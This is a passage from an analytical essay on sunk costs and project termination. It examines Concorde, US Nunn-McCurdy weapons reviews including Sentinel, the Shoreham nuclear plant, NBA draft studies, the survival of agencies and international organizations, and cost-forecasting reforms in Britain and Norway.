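Sixteen airlines had reserved 74 Concordes by 1967. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called these reservations "phoney orders" because they did not oblige the airlines to buy. In January 1973 Pan American gave up its seven options, and TWA's management recommended giving up its six. Time magazine reported that a Concorde with spare parts cost $46 million and carried at most 128 passengers, while a Boeing 747 cost $25 million and carried 375. Pan American calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger. The manufacturers needed at least 150 sales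 to break even, but only the British and French state airlines bought any.

Labour won the February 1974 election, and Benn, again the responsible minister, published figures that earlier governments had kept secret. Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament, gives his cost estimates for several options over the next four years. Stopping at once would cost Britain £80 million, including redundancy and unemployment payments. Completing the 16 aircraft already under way would cost £205–245 million, including £90 million of investment by the state-owned British Airways. Finishing would therefore cost £125–165 million more than stopping. The estimates left out any damages Britain might owe to France and the airline's operating losses, which Sakade puts at £110 million over ten years.

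Few economic arguments for finishing Concorde remained. In June, Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister, gave Parliament an estimate of how completing the 16 aircraft would affect the balance of payments by 1986. The estimate ranged from a loss of £30 million to a gain of £10 million, according to Hansard. Concorde supported up to 21,000 British jobs, 9,000 of them in Bristol, but officials concluded that canceling it would have little effect on the aircraft industry as a whole. Denis Healey, the finance minister, told the Cabinet that the economic case for cancellation was overwhelming.

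Benn was the project's main defender in the Cabinet. He represented a Bristol constituency, and the test pilot Brian Trubshaw remembered that at a mass meeting of aircraft workers, someone handed Benn a note that read, in part, "your job depends on us". Benn came closer than anyone to making a sunk cost argument. When a member of Parliament asked about benefits to other industries, he replied that "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" had gone into the aircraft and deserved respect.

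But most of the Cabinet wanted to cancel if France would agree. Wilson asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, in June, and Chirac said no. Lord Elwyn-Jones, who as Attorney-General had advised against withdrawal in the 1960s, was now Lord Chancellor and still opposed leaving without French consent. In July, Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to complete only the 16 aircraft. The legal risk and French refusal explain this result better than Benn's arguments do, although Kelsey credits Benn's persistence with saving even the reduced program.

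Concorde entered service in January 1976, with flights from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. The governments later let the two airlines write off what they had paid for their aircraft and gave them the unsold ones. With premium fares and no purchase cost to recover, the flights eventually made an operating profit, and they continued until 2003.

The economist David Henderson, who had worked in the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit analysis in 1977. According to Kelsey, it estimated that Concorde and a British nuclear reactor program together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. Henderson called them two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. The estimate doesn't give a separate loss for Concorde. It also measures each program from its beginning, so it helps judge whether Britain should have started, not whether it should have stopped in 1968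 or 1974. Henderson blamed state engineers for monopolizing advice to ministers. Kelsey agrees that the engineers had too much influence, but shows that by 1970 officials were advising cancellation and ministers were ignoring them.

### How strong the legal threat was

The British papers can be used to estimate the chance of having to pay damages above which continuing would cost less than leaving. In the table, the saving from stopping is the spending avoided, minus lost sales revenue in the 1966 figure and payments to British manufacturers in the 1968 figure. Dividing the saving by the damages gives this break-even chance. Amounts are in millions of pounds, and the papers don't all count exactly the same costs.

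| Date | Saving before damages | Possible damages | Continuing was cheaper if the chance of paying exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1966 | 177 | about 210 | 84% |
| January 1968 | 150 | up to 200 | 75% |
| Summer 1970 | 150 | 40–230 | 65% at the highest figure |

In 1970, stopping Concorde would have been cheaper than continuing, even if Britain was certain to pay damages, as long as they came to less than £150 million.

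British lawyers were confident that France would win in court, but Britain would have to pay only if France sued. Handel Davies, an official who met his French counterpart in 1964, had no doubt that French officials would have sued. Jenkins later heard from senior sources he could not verify that France had been about to give up. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the trade ministry, believed, based on conversations many years later, that French lawyers had expected to lose. He noted that France had left another joint aircraft project without penalty.

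If Michell was right, the chance that Britain would have to pay damages was below one half, and on financial grounds it should have left the project at every date in the table. The legal threat was therefore probably weaker than ministers believed. But this evidence is hearsay from decades later, and ministers could not have known what France's lawyers were advising. Continuing was reasonable given the advice they had, at least until 1970, when the lower estimates of damages made it harder to defend.

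Sakade argues that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty for withdrawing would have. The program cost British taxpayers about £880 million, far more than any estimate of the damages. If France had finished the aircraft alone, though, the damages would have grown with its cost and could have exceeded the early estimates. But France would have struggled to finish it, because it had no suitable engine of its own. Sakade is probably right if France would have given up, but may be wrong otherwise.

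Britain's choices where the treaty did not bind it are the best test of the sunk-cost explanation. In late 1973 the manufacturers asked the two governments for another £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range, and France later proposed building three more aircraft. Britain had spent about £400 million on development by then. Officials across several departments advised against the improved model, and Wilson refused to go beyond 16 aircraft. A government trying to justify its past spending would probably have been tempted by a model that promised at least 130 sales.

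Michell remembered a persistent feeling that all would be well "if we could only just get over the next hump", so past effort and hope probably had some influence. But the government mostly paid for what it thought it was bound to build and refused the rest. In 1966, Trend had advised that future agreements of this kind should include a cost ceiling, so that the partners could reconsider if costs rose too far. Britain obtained an explicit right to refuse further production in the revised agreement of 1974, twelve years after signing the treaty.

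## Records of whether failing projects and institutions are ended

Concorde is famous partly because it was never canceled, so it is little evidence of how often governments cancel failing projects. U.S. records on the most expensive weapons programs are better evidence, because the Department of Defense must tell Congress when one goes far enough over budget, whether or not it is later canceled.

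### Weapons programs over a legal cost limit

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile went well over budget. Schwartz and O'Connor (2016) explain in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* that the law began as a reporting rule. Its sponsors hoped that bad publicity would make officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower objected that the rule would act too late, after costs had already risen.

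The law applies to a program's unit cost, which in its broadest version is

*unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ number of units*

A breach is "significant" if unit cost rises at least 15 percent above the current estimate or 30 percent above the original one. It is "critical" if the rise is at least 25 percent above the current estimate or 50 percent above the original. Congress added the comparison with the original estimate in a law for the 2006 fiscal year, because the department had been able to avoid breaches by revising the current estimate.

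In 2009 Congress went further and required the Defense Department to terminate any program with a critical breach unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it. The Secretary must certify that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the need, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. The Secretary must also certify that the program has higher priority than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control its costs. A certified program still loses its latest formal approval, and officials must restructure it before it can receive a new one.

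Termination is thus the default, but it rarely happens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical (*Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2011). The breaches involved 47 of the 134 major programs in that period, and 18 programs breached more than once. The department declined to certify only two programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system. Five others ended, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. The process therefore stopped between 4 and 15 percent of the breaching programs.

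Schwartz and O'Connor's figures for 2007 to 2015 overlap with GAO's and show a similar pattern. They list 24 critical breaches and name three programs from those years that the department canceled after a critical breach: the same helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a military radio. That is one cancellation for every eight critical breaches. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counts four cancellations, but it appears to include the Navy missile defense system, which the department canceled in 2001.

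A breach is a poor measure of failure, so these low rates don't prove that the department kept seven bad programs for every one it stopped. Suppose a weapon costs $100 million to develop and $1 million per unit to build, and the military plans to buy 100. The unit cost, including development, is $2 million. If the military decides it needs only 50, the unit cost rises to $3 million, which is a critical breach, although total spending falls from $200 million to $150 million. Something similar happened with the Small Diameter Bomb. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the department cut its order from 24,000 to 12,600, and the unit cost including development rose 17 percent. Congress has since relaxed some of the consequences of such breaches.

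Of the 37 significant and critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, 20 occurred after production had started. Much of the development money was already spent by then, so some of these programs were probably worth finishing. It is hard to tell which, because military benefits have no market price.

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) counts an average of 2.4 breaches a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 in the period GAO studied. Better estimates may explain some of the decline, but so may tighter budgets and a shortage of new programs. Managers can also change their plans to stay under the limit. The manager of a Marine Corps helicopter program reportedly said that it had cut its planned purchase of new aircraft from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

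The Nunn-McCurdy rules don't cover a faster procurement route that the Army used to develop augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets, but soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the headsets will stay in storage. The Army has ended that program and is starting another to develop a replacement, so a simple count could record the first program as either terminated or continued.

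Programs can also end years after a review allows them to continue. The Pentagon certified OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after a critical breach in 2016. The Space Force terminated it in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion, because it doubted that the system would be ready in time to be useful. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes such programs as structured to "fail slow", partly because officials are rewarded for committing money quickly. A study ending in 2017 would have counted OCX as a program that continued, so the low termination rates probably understate how many troubled programs eventually end. The rates are better evidence that the reviews themselves seldom end programs.

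### The Sentinel review

The largest recent test of the law is Sentinel, a program to replace the Minuteman III nuclear missiles that the United States keeps in underground silos. The Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach on January 18, 2024, according to the Department of Defense. At the time, it expected a 37 percent overrun and a two-year delay. By July the estimates had risen to 81 percent and at least three years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that even a modified version would cost $140.9 billion, with most of the increase in launch centers and related facilities rather than the missile.

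William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified the program anyway, concluding that it was essential to national security and had no acceptable alternative. Representative John Garamendi, a longtime critic, complained that the review had not examined whether the country needed to keep its land-based missiles at their current level. The Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* estimates the cost at about $202 billion, including future inflation.

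Sunk costs probably don't explain the decision, because development had begun only in 2020 and nearly all of the money was still unspent. Garamendi's complaint suggests a better explanation, which is that the department that wants the weapon also sets the military requirement. Under the law, an alternative program has to meet that requirement for less money. If the requirement is a new force of land-based missiles, few alternatives can meet it. The planners of the Betuweroute had narrowed their options in much the same way.

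The certification also required a finding that the new cost estimate was reasonable, but later changes to the plan have cast doubt on that finding. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure. In spring 2025, less than a year after the review, it decided that building new silos would be more effective than refurbishing the old ones. Up to 120 of the 450 new silos could be on land the Air Force doesn't yet own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). It has had to begin a new environmental review to supplement the one it completed in 2023.

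The department did impose the other consequences of a breach. It revoked Sentinel's Milestone B, the approval to enter full development. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reported that officials expected a new decision by the end of 2026. In July 2026, GAO found that the program was still restructuring and that nobody could tell whether the 2024 review's estimates were reliable until that decision was complete. About 18 percent of the software code had been written. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that new cost figures were still not ready.

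Sentinel's cost is still unsettled. In June 2026, GAO repeated a figure from a year earlier of more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate. That increase of about 37 percent matches what the Air Force expected before the review, not the 81 percent the review found. The review did force a redesign, which may save money. But officials faced a deadline for certifying the program, and they decided it should continue more than two years before they had a firm estimate of what continuing would cost.

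### Shoreham: how a project can outlast its reasons

In their 1993 study *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw tried to explain why the Shoreham nuclear power project on Long Island, New York, lasted as long as it did, which counts of terminations can't show. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the mid-1960s at an estimated cost of about $75 million. By the time the company agreed to give it up in 1989, it had spent more than $5 billion, and the plant had never sold any electricity.

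Ross and Staw divide the pressures to continue into types that tend to become important at different stages. The first are features of the project itself. Building the plant was a reasonable business decision in the 1960s, when demand for electricity was growing quickly, nuclear power looked cheap, and a company on an island had few other convenient sources of energy.

As costs rose, psychological and social pressures became more important. Managers had defended the plant in public and could see each setback as the last. Organizational pressures came later. The company had hired nuclear staff, built its plans around the plant, and borrowed so much that writing it off might have bankrupted it. Ross and Staw also include pressures from outside the company, since the nuclear industry and the federal government did not want local opposition to close a completed plant.

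The opposition was about evacuation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham was located, concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in the planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company finished the plant and tested it at low power, but could not run it commercially.

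William Catacosinos became the company's chief executive in 1984 and spent several more years trying to open the plant. If managers had been continuing only to protect their reputations, as in the model of Kanodia and colleagues, a new chief executive should have found it easier to stop. The organizational explanation fits better, because a new manager still has to deal with the company's debts even if he isn't blamed for them.

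The company gave up the plant in a 1989 settlement that shifted much of the loss to its customers. It transferred the plant to the state for one dollar, and the state allowed it to raise electricity prices. Suppose that abandoning a plant would cost its owner 5 through bankruptcy, and that fighting on would cost an expected 3. The owner fights on. If customers take over 3 of the loss from abandonment, the owner's cost falls to 2 and it stops, even though the total loss is still 5. The possibility of such a deal is also a kind of soft budget constraint, since a company that expects one has less reason to stop early.

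In 1985 New York's utility regulator ruled that about $1.4 billion of the Shoreham plant's cost resulted from imprudent management and could not be charged to customers. The ruling reduced what shareholders could recover but didn't stop the project, and customers still paid for most of a plant that never served them.

It is also debatable when Shoreham became a failure. By the mid-1980s the plant was almost complete, so the remaining cost was small compared with the value of the electricity it might generate over decades. The case for continuing depended mostly on the chance of a license, and federal regulators granted a full-power license in April 1989, after the company agreed to close the plant. Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because it was extreme. Their stages are a useful guide to what to look for in other projects, but a single case can't show how often projects pass through them.

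### Expensive basketball players

Professional sports are a cleaner test of whether past spending affects real decisions, because coaches make the same choice repeatedly and anyone can see how the players perform. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. An early choice is valuable, and a team that uses one can't get it back. A coach who wants to win should give playing time to whoever plays best, regardless of when the team chose him.

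In *Sunk Costs in the NBA* (1995), Barry Staw and Ha Hoang studied players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. After accounting for scoring, rebounding, assists and other statistics, as well as injuries, trades and position, they found that players played about 23 more minutes in their second season for each place earlier they were drafted. A player chosen fifth would therefore play about 230 minutes more than an equally productive player chosen fifteenth, in a season when a team plays a little under 4,000 minutes. First-round players also stayed in the league about three years longer than second-round players.

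This looks like escalation outside the laboratory, among professionals with strong reasons to win. But draft position is also evidence of a player's ability. Scouts may have seen skills that early statistics miss, in which case a coach who keeps playing a high pick is making a sensible forecast. Teams may also play famous newcomers because fans will pay to watch them.

Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber tested these alternatives in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (1999), using data from later drafts and better controls, including one for how good a player seemed before the draft. Draft position still had an effect, but it was smaller and statistically weaker than the one Staw and Hoang found. Part of the original result therefore probably reflected reasonable beliefs about talent rather than reluctance to waste a pick.

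A later paper, *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Daniel Leeds, Michael Leeds and Akira Motomura, 2015), found even less of an effect. It compared players drafted just on either side of important cutoffs, such as the end of the first round. These players should be about equally talented, although teams value the picks differently. The paper found no sign that being on the more prestigious side earned a player extra playing time. This method can miss an effect that grows gradually with each place in the draft, but the result makes a large effect unlikely.

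Together, the studies suggest that past investment may influence professionals a little when feedback is frequent and replacements are available. Public projects are harder to judge, because a minister may wait ten years to learn whether a railway is useful and has no second railway ready to replace it. These conditions leave more room for wishful thinking, but they also give the minister better reasons to continue.

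### Agencies and international organizations

An institution can last much longer than a project because it has no completion date. Political scientists long assumed that government agencies are almost never ended. The main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which found that 148 of the 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973.

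Kaufman compared two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that was both created and closed between them. David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the year each began. He found that 62 percent had been terminated.

The difference also depends on how termination is defined. Lewis tracked each agency in the government's official directory and counted it as terminated if it lost its separate identity, but not if it only changed its name. An agency can therefore count as terminated while its staff continue much the same work in another department. This makes 62 percent too high as an estimate of how often governments stop funding useless activities. It is a better guide to whether an agency's founders can expect it to last in the form they designed.

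Lewis identified political turnover as one of the main causes of agency termination. An agency was in more danger when people who had opposed its creation came to power. Terminations are therefore not necessarily a sign that government corrects its mistakes. A new administration can close an effective agency because it dislikes the agency's purpose, and keep an ineffective one that its supporters value.

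*Death of International Organizations* (2020), by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations in its data, founded between 1815 and 2015, no longer existed. Such organizations are supposed to be even harder to close because many governments have to agree. The paper counts an organization as dead if it was formally dissolved, merged with another, replaced by a successor, or stopped functioning without being formally abolished. The League of Nations therefore counts as dead, although it handed its assets and some of its work to the United Nations in 1946 and much of its purpose survived.

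A related 2021 article, *What Kills International Organisations?*, found that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading reason these organizations ended. New organizations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the most vulnerable. Having many members and a permanent secretariat therefore helps protect an organization, whether or not its work is valuable.

Julia Gray's 2018 article, *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organizations, many of them regional trade groups. It classed an organization as alive if it was making progress toward the goals in its mandate, and as a "zombie" if it kept operating, for example by holding meetings, without making such progress. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were essentially dead.

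By those figures, about 42 percent of the surviving organizations were zombies. Counting survival as success would put the success rate for all the organizations at nine in ten, when only about half were successful. Gray's explanation is that organizations did better when their officials had some independence and when they could attract capable staff, which depends partly on whether people want to live in the city where the secretariat is.

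Keeping a zombie organization isn't necessarily escalation of commitment, because it may cost members very little and its treaty and secretariat could become useful if governments later want to cooperate. Suppose an organization costs its members 1 a year and has a 5 percent chance each year of preventing a loss of 30. Its average benefit is 1.5 a year, which is more than it costs, even though in most years it will appear to do nothing. But the same argument could justify keeping any idle institution, so the argument needs some evidence that the organization could act if needed.

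### Survival and accountability

Whether a project or institution was ended does not show whether anyone was held accountable for a bad decision. The Shoreham nuclear plant closed, but the utility's customers paid for much of it. A program can also survive while the people in charge of it lose their jobs, and closing an agency may punish employees who had no part in designing it.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act addresses accountability more directly than most laws. When the Defense Department reports a breach, it must name the military and civilian officials responsible for managing the program and controlling its cost. Schwartz and O'Connor cite a 2006 presentation by Gary Payton, an Air Force official, which traced breaches to unrealistically low estimates made five to ten years earlier. The requirement is therefore less useful than it sounds, because the officials named may have inherited the low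 estimate from people who have since moved on.

Contractors may also face little penalty. GAO found that the F-35 fighter program paid hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, under terms that let the contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. Continuing the program after a critical breach may have been justified, since the F-35 was central to the plans of three US services, but that would not justify the fees.

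### Useful projects left half-built

Governments can also stop projects too soon. For *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (2017), Martin Williams compiled a database of more than 14,000 small local government projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimated that a third of the projects that start are never completed, and that these consume nearly a fifth of local government investment.

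Those two figures imply that an unfinished project uses, on average, about half as much money as a finished one. Suppose a school costs 10 to build and is worth 12 to its village, and the builders leave after spending 5. Finishing it would cost 5 more, while building another school elsewhere would cost 10 for the same benefit. A council that starts the new one misapplies the rule of ignoring sunk costs, because it overlooks how much less the old school now costs to finish.

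Williams attributes unfinished projects to the way councils make collective decisions. Each member wants a project in their own area, and there is too little money for all of them. A majority may agree to start one set of schools this year, and then a different majority may form next year and move the money to new ones. Every member might prefer a rule that the council finishes what it starts, but no majority can bind the next one to follow it. Williams found that the pattern of unfinished projects did not fit two other explanations, corruption and the idea that politicians use projects mainly to reward supporters.

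Ghana's councils can't credibly promise to continue projects, which is almost the reverse of the soft budget constraint, where a funder can't credibly promise to stop. Completion rates also differed by which fund paid for a project, and Williams concludes that the rules attached to money can help councils finish more of what they start. A firmer commitment would therefore help in Ghana, although it would have made the Concorde project even harder to leave.

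Rich countries abandon half-finished work too. The US Navy spent $1.84 billion to begin modernizing four cruisers, then retired them before they deployed, and GAO calls all of that money wasted. Retiring them may still have been right if finishing the work would have cost more than a few extra years of service were worth. In November 2025 the Navy also stopped work on four of the six frigates it had under contract, which it had ordered before their design was complete.

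## Measures meant to keep large commitments honest and stoppable

Britain had no agreed way to withdraw from Concorde, while Ghana's councils could too easily abandon half-built schools. A rule that only made projects easier to cancel would have helped Britain but worsened the problem in Ghana. The measures with the best evidence give the sponsor a realistic cost estimate before the main commitment.

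### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting estimates a project's cost from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps. First, the forecaster chooses a group of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project to be relevant. Next, the forecaster works out how often those projects overran and by how much. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and adjusts its estimate.

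The method comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. Kahneman once belonged to a team in Israel that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then estimated from memory that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on despite this forecast, which proved accurate. They finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

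In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring local authorities that applied for funding to add a percentage, called an uplift, to their cost estimates. Flyvbjerg helped calculate the uplifts, which apply to the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The last column shows the average overruns in his earlier data.

| Project type | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk | Average past overrun |
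|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 20.4% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 33.8% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 44.7% |

Suppose planners estimate that a road will cost £100 million. A funder who accepts a 50 percent chance of an overrun should budget £115 million. Cutting that chance to 20 percent would take £132 million, and cutting it to 10 percent would take £145 million.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level for funders with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But such a funder needs to budget for the average overrun rather than the median. The average is higher than the 50 percent uplift for all three types, because a few projects with very large overruns pull it up. A department that budgeted all its bridges and tunnels at the 50 percent level would run about 9 percent short. The shortfall would be far larger for IT projects, because extreme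 overruns are more common among them.

### Whether the uplifts worked

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after the government adopted the method. Their costs overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent in an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects. Park also found that 62 percent of the British projects finished within budget, against a target of 50 percent. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53 percent of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70 percent.

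The fall from 38 to 5 percent exaggerates the effect, because the earlier review also covered buildings and IT, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads. Roads in Flyvbjerg's older data overran their estimates by 20.4 percent. If roads had kept overrunning their unadjusted estimates by that much, adding 15 percent to every budget would have left an average overrun of 4.7 percent (1.204 ÷ 1.15 = 1.047). Park's British roads overran by 4.66 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the older data came from 20 countries, but it suggests that the uplifts made budgets more realistic without making roads cheaper.

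That is still useful, because ministers saw an estimate closer to the true cost before they committed. But the costs of individual projects remained hard to predict. The British results ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, and varied more than the American ones. Park also left out canceled projects and any cost growth before the design was complete.

One objection is that people will spend a generous budget simply because it is there. Flyvbjerg acknowledges the risk and recommends tight contracts and firm cost control alongside the uplifts. The road figures show little sign of such spending, which should have pushed the average overrun above 4.7 percent.

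Promoters can also defeat an uplift by lowering their estimates to offset it. A promoter who knows that the department will add 32 percent can submit an estimate of £76 million and get a budget of about £100 million, so a road that will probably cost more than that still looks affordable. Flyvbjerg therefore expects the method to do little where sponsors understate costs on purpose, unless independent reviewers check the estimates and sponsors face penalties for misleading ones. Kahneman was more hopeful, telling Park that the method should reduce deliberate distortion too, as long as an independent agency carries out the check.

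The first practical use in Britain had that safeguard. In 2004 the promoter of an Edinburgh tram line estimated that it would cost about £320 million, including an allowance for risk. Consultants working for a committee of the Scottish Parliament applied the official uplifts to the promoter's base estimate. They found that the project had an even chance of staying within a budget of £357 million and an 80 percent chance of staying within £400 million.

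Reference class forecasting can fail even on railways, where data are plentiful. In 2009 Denmark's parliament approved 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals, using a reference class forecast, and the project still missed its objectives. Themsen (2019), who followed the project for *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, argues that everyone who helps produce an estimate skews it, so statistics can't remove the bias. One failure doesn't establish that, but forecasters have to choose which past projects count as similar, and that choice can be biased too.

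### The belief that a project has no precedent

Managers who think their project is unique have no reason to look for a reference class. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) call this belief uniqueness bias. They asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with a cost overrun 5 percentage points higher, so projects rated ten overran by 45 points more than projects rated one. Of the projects rated ten, 37 percent went more than 75 percent over budget.

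The researchers then compared the 59 projects rated seven or higher with 6,219 others, and found that in every case the same organization or industry had already done something similar. One manager had given a ten to installing a standard warehouse system in the Czech Republic. His company had already installed the same software at nearly 1,000 sites, all in other countries.

The survey evidence doesn't establish Flyvbjerg and colleagues' conclusion that believing a project is unique causes overruns by stopping managers from learning. Managers also tended to give high uniqueness ratings to complex projects and to those whose requirements kept changing. Neither feature had a significant effect by itself, but a survey can't rule out other differences between the projects. A manager whose project is in trouble might also call it unique as an excuse.

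Their standard for a precedent can also be very loose. They endorse the view that the telegraph and the fax machine were precedents for text messaging. Nothing is unique by that standard, but the history of the telegraph would be a poor guide to the cost of a phone network. Their more practical advice is to break an unfamiliar project into familiar parts. For example, a planner can forecast the buildings and computers separately and admit that the rest has no good reference class.

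Even a poor reference class may provide a lower limit for cost overruns. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much nuclear companies should pay toward closing their power plants, but no country had completed such a program. The official proposed using overruns on roads and railways as a minimum, assuming nuclear work would be riskier. The payments would then be adjusted as evidence came in.

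### Norway's two reviews

After a series of large cost overruns in the 1980s and 1990s, Norway made it compulsory in 2000 for outside reviewers to check the estimates for big state projects. It added a review at an earlier stage in 2006. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025) contains the current rules, which cover most state projects expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner (roughly €100 million) and digital projects above 300 million kroner.

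Norway's quality assurance scheme has two reviews. The first takes place before the government chooses what kind of project it wants. The responsible ministry has to compare at least two different solutions with doing nothing, and outside consultants check the comparison. In the second, consultants examine the cost estimate and the project management plan before parliament approves the money. The finance ministry and the ministry that wants the project jointly commission each review. According to *The quality assurance scheme*, published by NTNU, the Norwegian university that studies these projects, ministries have to use consultants from an approved list.

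The rules also cover reserves. Parliament normally sets the total budget at an amount that has an 85 percent chance of being enough, minus the value of cuts that planners have identified in advance. The agency running the project gets a lower target, which it has an even chance of meeting. If the budget is 1.2 billion kroner and the target is 1 billion, the agency is supposed to deliver the project for 1 billion, and the other 200 million is held in reserve.

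The reviewed projects had far smaller overruns than those in most other databases. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reports that 94 projects cost on average 4.4 percent more than the agency's target and 4.8 percent less than the approved budget. About 74 percent stayed within the budget. If the estimates had been right, the share should have been nearer 85 percent, although the planned cuts lower it a little.

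The reviews may have made some agencies too cautious. Odeck and Welde's study of Norwegian roads found that overruns fell after the reviews began, but the road authorities' estimates became systematically too high, while the consultants' estimates were more accurate. An agency that gets into trouble only for overruns has a reason to pad its estimates. Padding ten similar roads by 10 percent each ties up enough money to build another.

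A larger weakness is that costs can rise before the second review. Welde reports that the estimated cost of the average Norwegian road rose 30 to 50 percent during early planning, with almost no overrun during construction. If ministers choose a road at 100, parliament approves it at 140 and the builders finish it for 140, the official overrun is zero, although the real commitment may have come at the lower price, as with the Betuweroute. In response, the government began in 2017 to set a cost target when it chooses a concept and to require agencies to log later changes (Hanssen 2025, *The Norwegian state project model*).

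According to Hanssen, a finance ministry official, the government rejected or shelved 71 of 128 proposals (55%) after the first review and 29 of 237 (12%) after the second. The American Nunn-McCurdy reviews, which start only after costs have risen, seldom end a program. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because a proposal has few contractors and employees to defend it. But some of the shelved projects may return, and ministries drop many early ideas without any outside review.

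Politicians can also bypass the review process. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* describes city transport packages in Norway, where national and local governments negotiate roads and railways as a bundle. Each large project still needs a review, but rejecting one could disrupt the whole agreement. Two state-owned companies that build roads and railways arrange their own checks in place of the second review. The paper also cites an evaluation of 20 finished Norwegian projects, which did well on cost and schedule but worst on the ratio of benefits to costs, so an accurate cost estimate doesn't ensure that a project is worth building.

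### Repeatable designs

A sponsor can also make each bet smaller by building many copies of something small. Engineers learn from each copy, a failure destroys only one, and the sponsor can stop after any copy and keep using the ones already built. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, call this a platform strategy. They compared 181 NASA missions, which they treat as one-off designs, with 22 missions by SpaceX, which started with a small rocket and reused its engines and methods in larger ones. They had data on cost and schedule overruns for only some of the 203 missions.

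| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% (118 missions) | 1.1% (16 missions) |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% (122 missions) | 39.8% (15 missions) |
| Average time from commitment to launch | 82 months | 49 months |

The cost comparison uses different baselines. NASA's overruns start from its internal estimate at the decision to invest, while SpaceX's start from the price it offered a customer. If SpaceX spent more than it expected on a fixed-price contract, it absorbed the extra cost and the customer paid the same price. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this difference favors SpaceX, but think it is too small to explain the gap. They checked that SpaceX couldn't have stayed solvent while selling launches at a tenth of their cost. This answers doubts about its low prices well, but SpaceX could still have had sizable internal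 overruns without going bankrupt.

The schedule figures are a fairer test of forecasting than the cost figures, because a fixed price doesn't hide a late launch. All 15 SpaceX missions with schedule data were late, and the difference between the two organizations' average delays was not statistically significant. With so few SpaceX missions, a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the contrast between the cost and schedule results suggests that the fixed-price contracts explain much of why the cost overrun was so tiny.

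Differences in mission probably explain much of the rest. SpaceX mostly carried cargo into orbit and could repeat nearly the same flight, while many of NASA's missions had to do something new when they arrived. NASA's Mars Observer carried eight scientific instruments worth $479 million, and controllers lost contact with it three days before it was due to orbit Mars. A cheap, reliable rocket would have lowered the cost of getting there, but NASA would still have had to design the instruments.

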